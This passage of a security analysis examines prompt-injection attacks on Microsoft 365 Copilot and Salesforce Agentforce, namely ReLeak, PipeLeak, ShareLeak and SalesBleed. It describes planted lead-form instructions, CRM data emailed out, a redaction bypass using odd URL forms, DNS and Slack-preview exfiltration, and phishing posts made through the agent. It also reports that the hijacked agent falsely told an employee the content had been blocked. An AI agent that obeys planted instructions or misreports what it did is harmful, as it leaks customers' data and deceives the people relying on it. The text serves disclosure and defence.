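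Later evidence supports Ravia, at least for Microsoft. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by the security company Cato Networks on 3 December 2026, describes three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three were "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything malicious. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team that disclosed EchoLeak also found these attacks, and that an email the victim had never opened was enough to start each one. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers, but the researchers still concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato also sells AI security, but its three working attacks are better evidence than a general warning.

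Willison's and Ravia's views are largely compatible. If Ravia is right that attackers will keep finding ways to plant instructions, blocking what those instructions can send out becomes more important. It is less clear whether a company can find every way data could leave a product as large as Agentforce.

### PipeLeak and the email route

On 15 April 2026 Capsule published an attack on Agentforce called PipeLeak, along with ShareLeak. PipeLeak began the same way as ForcedLeak, with instructions planted through a public lead form. CSO Online reports that the agent then retrieved CRM data with a function called `GetLeadsInformation` and emailed the data out.

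The allowlist was irrelevant to the attack Capsule reported, because the agent used an email tool that its owner had given it and needed no web address. Capsule's finding agrees with Adversa AI's report that data could still leave by email after the 2025 patch, but it doesn't show that the allowlist failed to block untrusted URLs.

Capsule also showed that one form entry could extract many records. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the testers never reached a limit: "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM." The employee saw no sign that data had left. Paz's remark doesn't include the number of records in the test system, so it is weak evidence of how much an attacker could take from a large company before anyone noticed. Still, limiting how many records an agent may email at once would be an obvious precaution, and Capsule didn't encounter such a limit.

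The OECD entry on the two attacks describes the vulnerabilities as "exploited in practice". This seems to be a mistake in the AI-generated text, because the press reports describe Capsule's own demonstrations but mention no theft from a real company.

### Salesforce's reply on human approval

By Capsule's account, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", meaning that the leak depended on how a customer had set up its agent. Salesforce pointed out that customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," Paz told VentureBeat.

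Salesforce had a point, because customers decide whether their agents can send email, and an agent without an email tool couldn't have leaked data this way. But the approval step was optional, so customers who gave an agent an email tool were exposed if they left the other settings alone, as many presumably do. Capsule's researchers called this an insecure default, which is a stronger criticism than Paz's remark about autonomy.

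Paz's remark overstates what approval would involve. To stop PipeLeak, a person would have to approve only emails that leave the company, not every operation. The agent could still look up records, write summaries and draft replies by itself. VentureBeat recommends this narrower approval as an interim measure. Capsule also has a commercial reason to find human approval inadequate, because it sells software that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) announced the company's launch on the day PipeLeak became public.

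Approval has a different weakness because it depends on the approver noticing that something is wrong. Employees who ask an agent to deal with a lead expect it to write to that lead. If the attacker gave their own address on the form, the recipient would look normal, and only the body of the email would show the stolen records. A busy employee might not read it. A company can't easily protect email with a list of approved recipients either, because an attacker's address can look like any other lead's. VentureBeat suggests limiting Copilot Studio agents to addresses inside the organisation, but then a sales agent couldn't answer new customers.

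Reports differ on whether Salesforce fixed PipeLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that both companies had issued patches, while Capsule maintained that Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak's web route but left the email route open. The difference is probably due to a statement Salesforce made after VentureBeat published its article. According to the news site Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human approval by default for actions that send email.

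If that is right, Salesforce changed the default that Capsule had criticised, although it had earlier described the problem as one of customer configuration. Customers who want less protection now have to change the setting themselves. But the phrase "specific scenario" is narrow and doesn't imply that Salesforce looked for the same weakness in tools other than email.

Salesforce had also issued no CVE number or public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published its findings, whereas Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number, CVE-2026-21520, and a severity score of 7.5. Capsule called Microsoft's decision "highly unusual" for a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents. Salesforce was therefore following common industry practice, but its customers had no official notice to check their agents' email settings.

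### SalesBleed and the gap in the redaction check

On 24 September 2026, Zenity's research team published SalesBleed, a set of three problems in Agentforce. The attack again started with a Web-to-Lead form, but it went through the allowlist rather than around it, as PipeLeak had.

Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that the redaction software mishandled certain forms of web address, so it left an address in the answer that it should have replaced with a placeholder. Checking addresses against a list has this weakness because the software must first recognise the address in the text, then read it the same way as the program that will open it. If the two read it differently, the check can pass an untrusted address that the browser will still contact, so an attacker can look for an unusual way of writing the address.

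Poireault reports that the data left using the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a server's name into the numerical address computers need to connect to it. When a computer looks up a name, its query normally reaches a name server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can have the stolen text written into a server name, so that the query delivers the text even if the computer never connects to the server.

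Antipov describes the leak a little differently, as a browser's request for an image with CRM data in its address. The two accounts are consistent if the data was in the image's server name, because the browser has to look up that name before it can request the image. Neither writer explains why the browser's Content Security Policy didn't prevent the leak. It may be because the policy doesn't reliably block every DNS lookup.

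Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The deal sizes bear out part of Noma's 2025 warning about sales pipeline data. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent in Zenity's test environment could read the company's Accounts records as well as its Leads. Reading them broke no access rule. If the company had limited the agent to the records it needed for handling leads, the same attack would have exposed much less.

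According to Antipov, after the data had left, Agentforce could also tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content. This is worse than no message, because an employee who saw it would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and would have no reason to report a leak.

Poireault writes that the attack required no interaction from the victim, but an employee still had to ask the agent about the lead, as in ForcedLeak. "Zero-click" here means the employee didn't have to click a link. The planted record also stayed in the CRM, so each new question about the lead could trigger the instructions again.

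### Slack and the remaining repairs

SalesBleed's other two problems involved Slack. When someone posts a link there, Slack automatically contacts the linked site to build a preview. Zenity used this to send data out as soon as a link from the agent appeared in a message. Employees' browsers don't need to load anything, so the rules Salesforce sends to browsers offer no protection. An address that gets past the redaction can leak data through any service that opens links automatically.

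The third problem didn't require data to leave the company. Agentforce's Reply to a Slack Thread action could post messages without approval and without clearly showing who had prompted them. A stranger could use a web form to make the agent post a phishing message, meant to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. Employees would be more likely to trust the message than an outside email because it came from their own company's agent.

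Salesforce repaired the problems in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Zenity's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Zenity reports the problems to Salesforce | 0 |
| 18 August | Salesforce fixes the redaction bypass | 78 |
| 20 August | Zenity confirms that Slack messages now identify who prompted them | 80 |
| 21 September | Zenity confirms the last repair, which requires approval before the agent posts | 112 |
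| 24 September | Zenity publishes its findings | 115 |

The 18 August fix covered only the redaction bypass, although Poireault describes it as the full fix. Antipov and 三村 both report that Zenity confirmed this fix on 19 August and the complete set of fixes on 21 September. Salesforce took 78 days to fix the redaction check, nearly twice the 42 days it had taken to start enforcing the allowlist in 2025. Fixing the check looks like the smaller task, but Salesforce may have spent much of that time testing the fix against the many legitimate ways of writing an address.

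Customers had no CVE number to track during this period or afterwards. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had exploited SalesBleed, and Zenity reports that the attacks it published no longer work.

The missing approval for Slack messages is harder to excuse than the redaction bypass, which depended on an obscure parsing error. Salesforce had announced confirmations in August 2025, yet Zenity found in 2026 that Reply to a Slack Thread, part of a standard set of actions, did not require one. Salesforce may have introduced the action after that announcement, but PipeLeak had shown by April what an agent could do with an unapproved email, and Salesforce had responded by changing the default for email. A review of every action that sends messages would probably have found the Slack problem before Zenity reported it in June.
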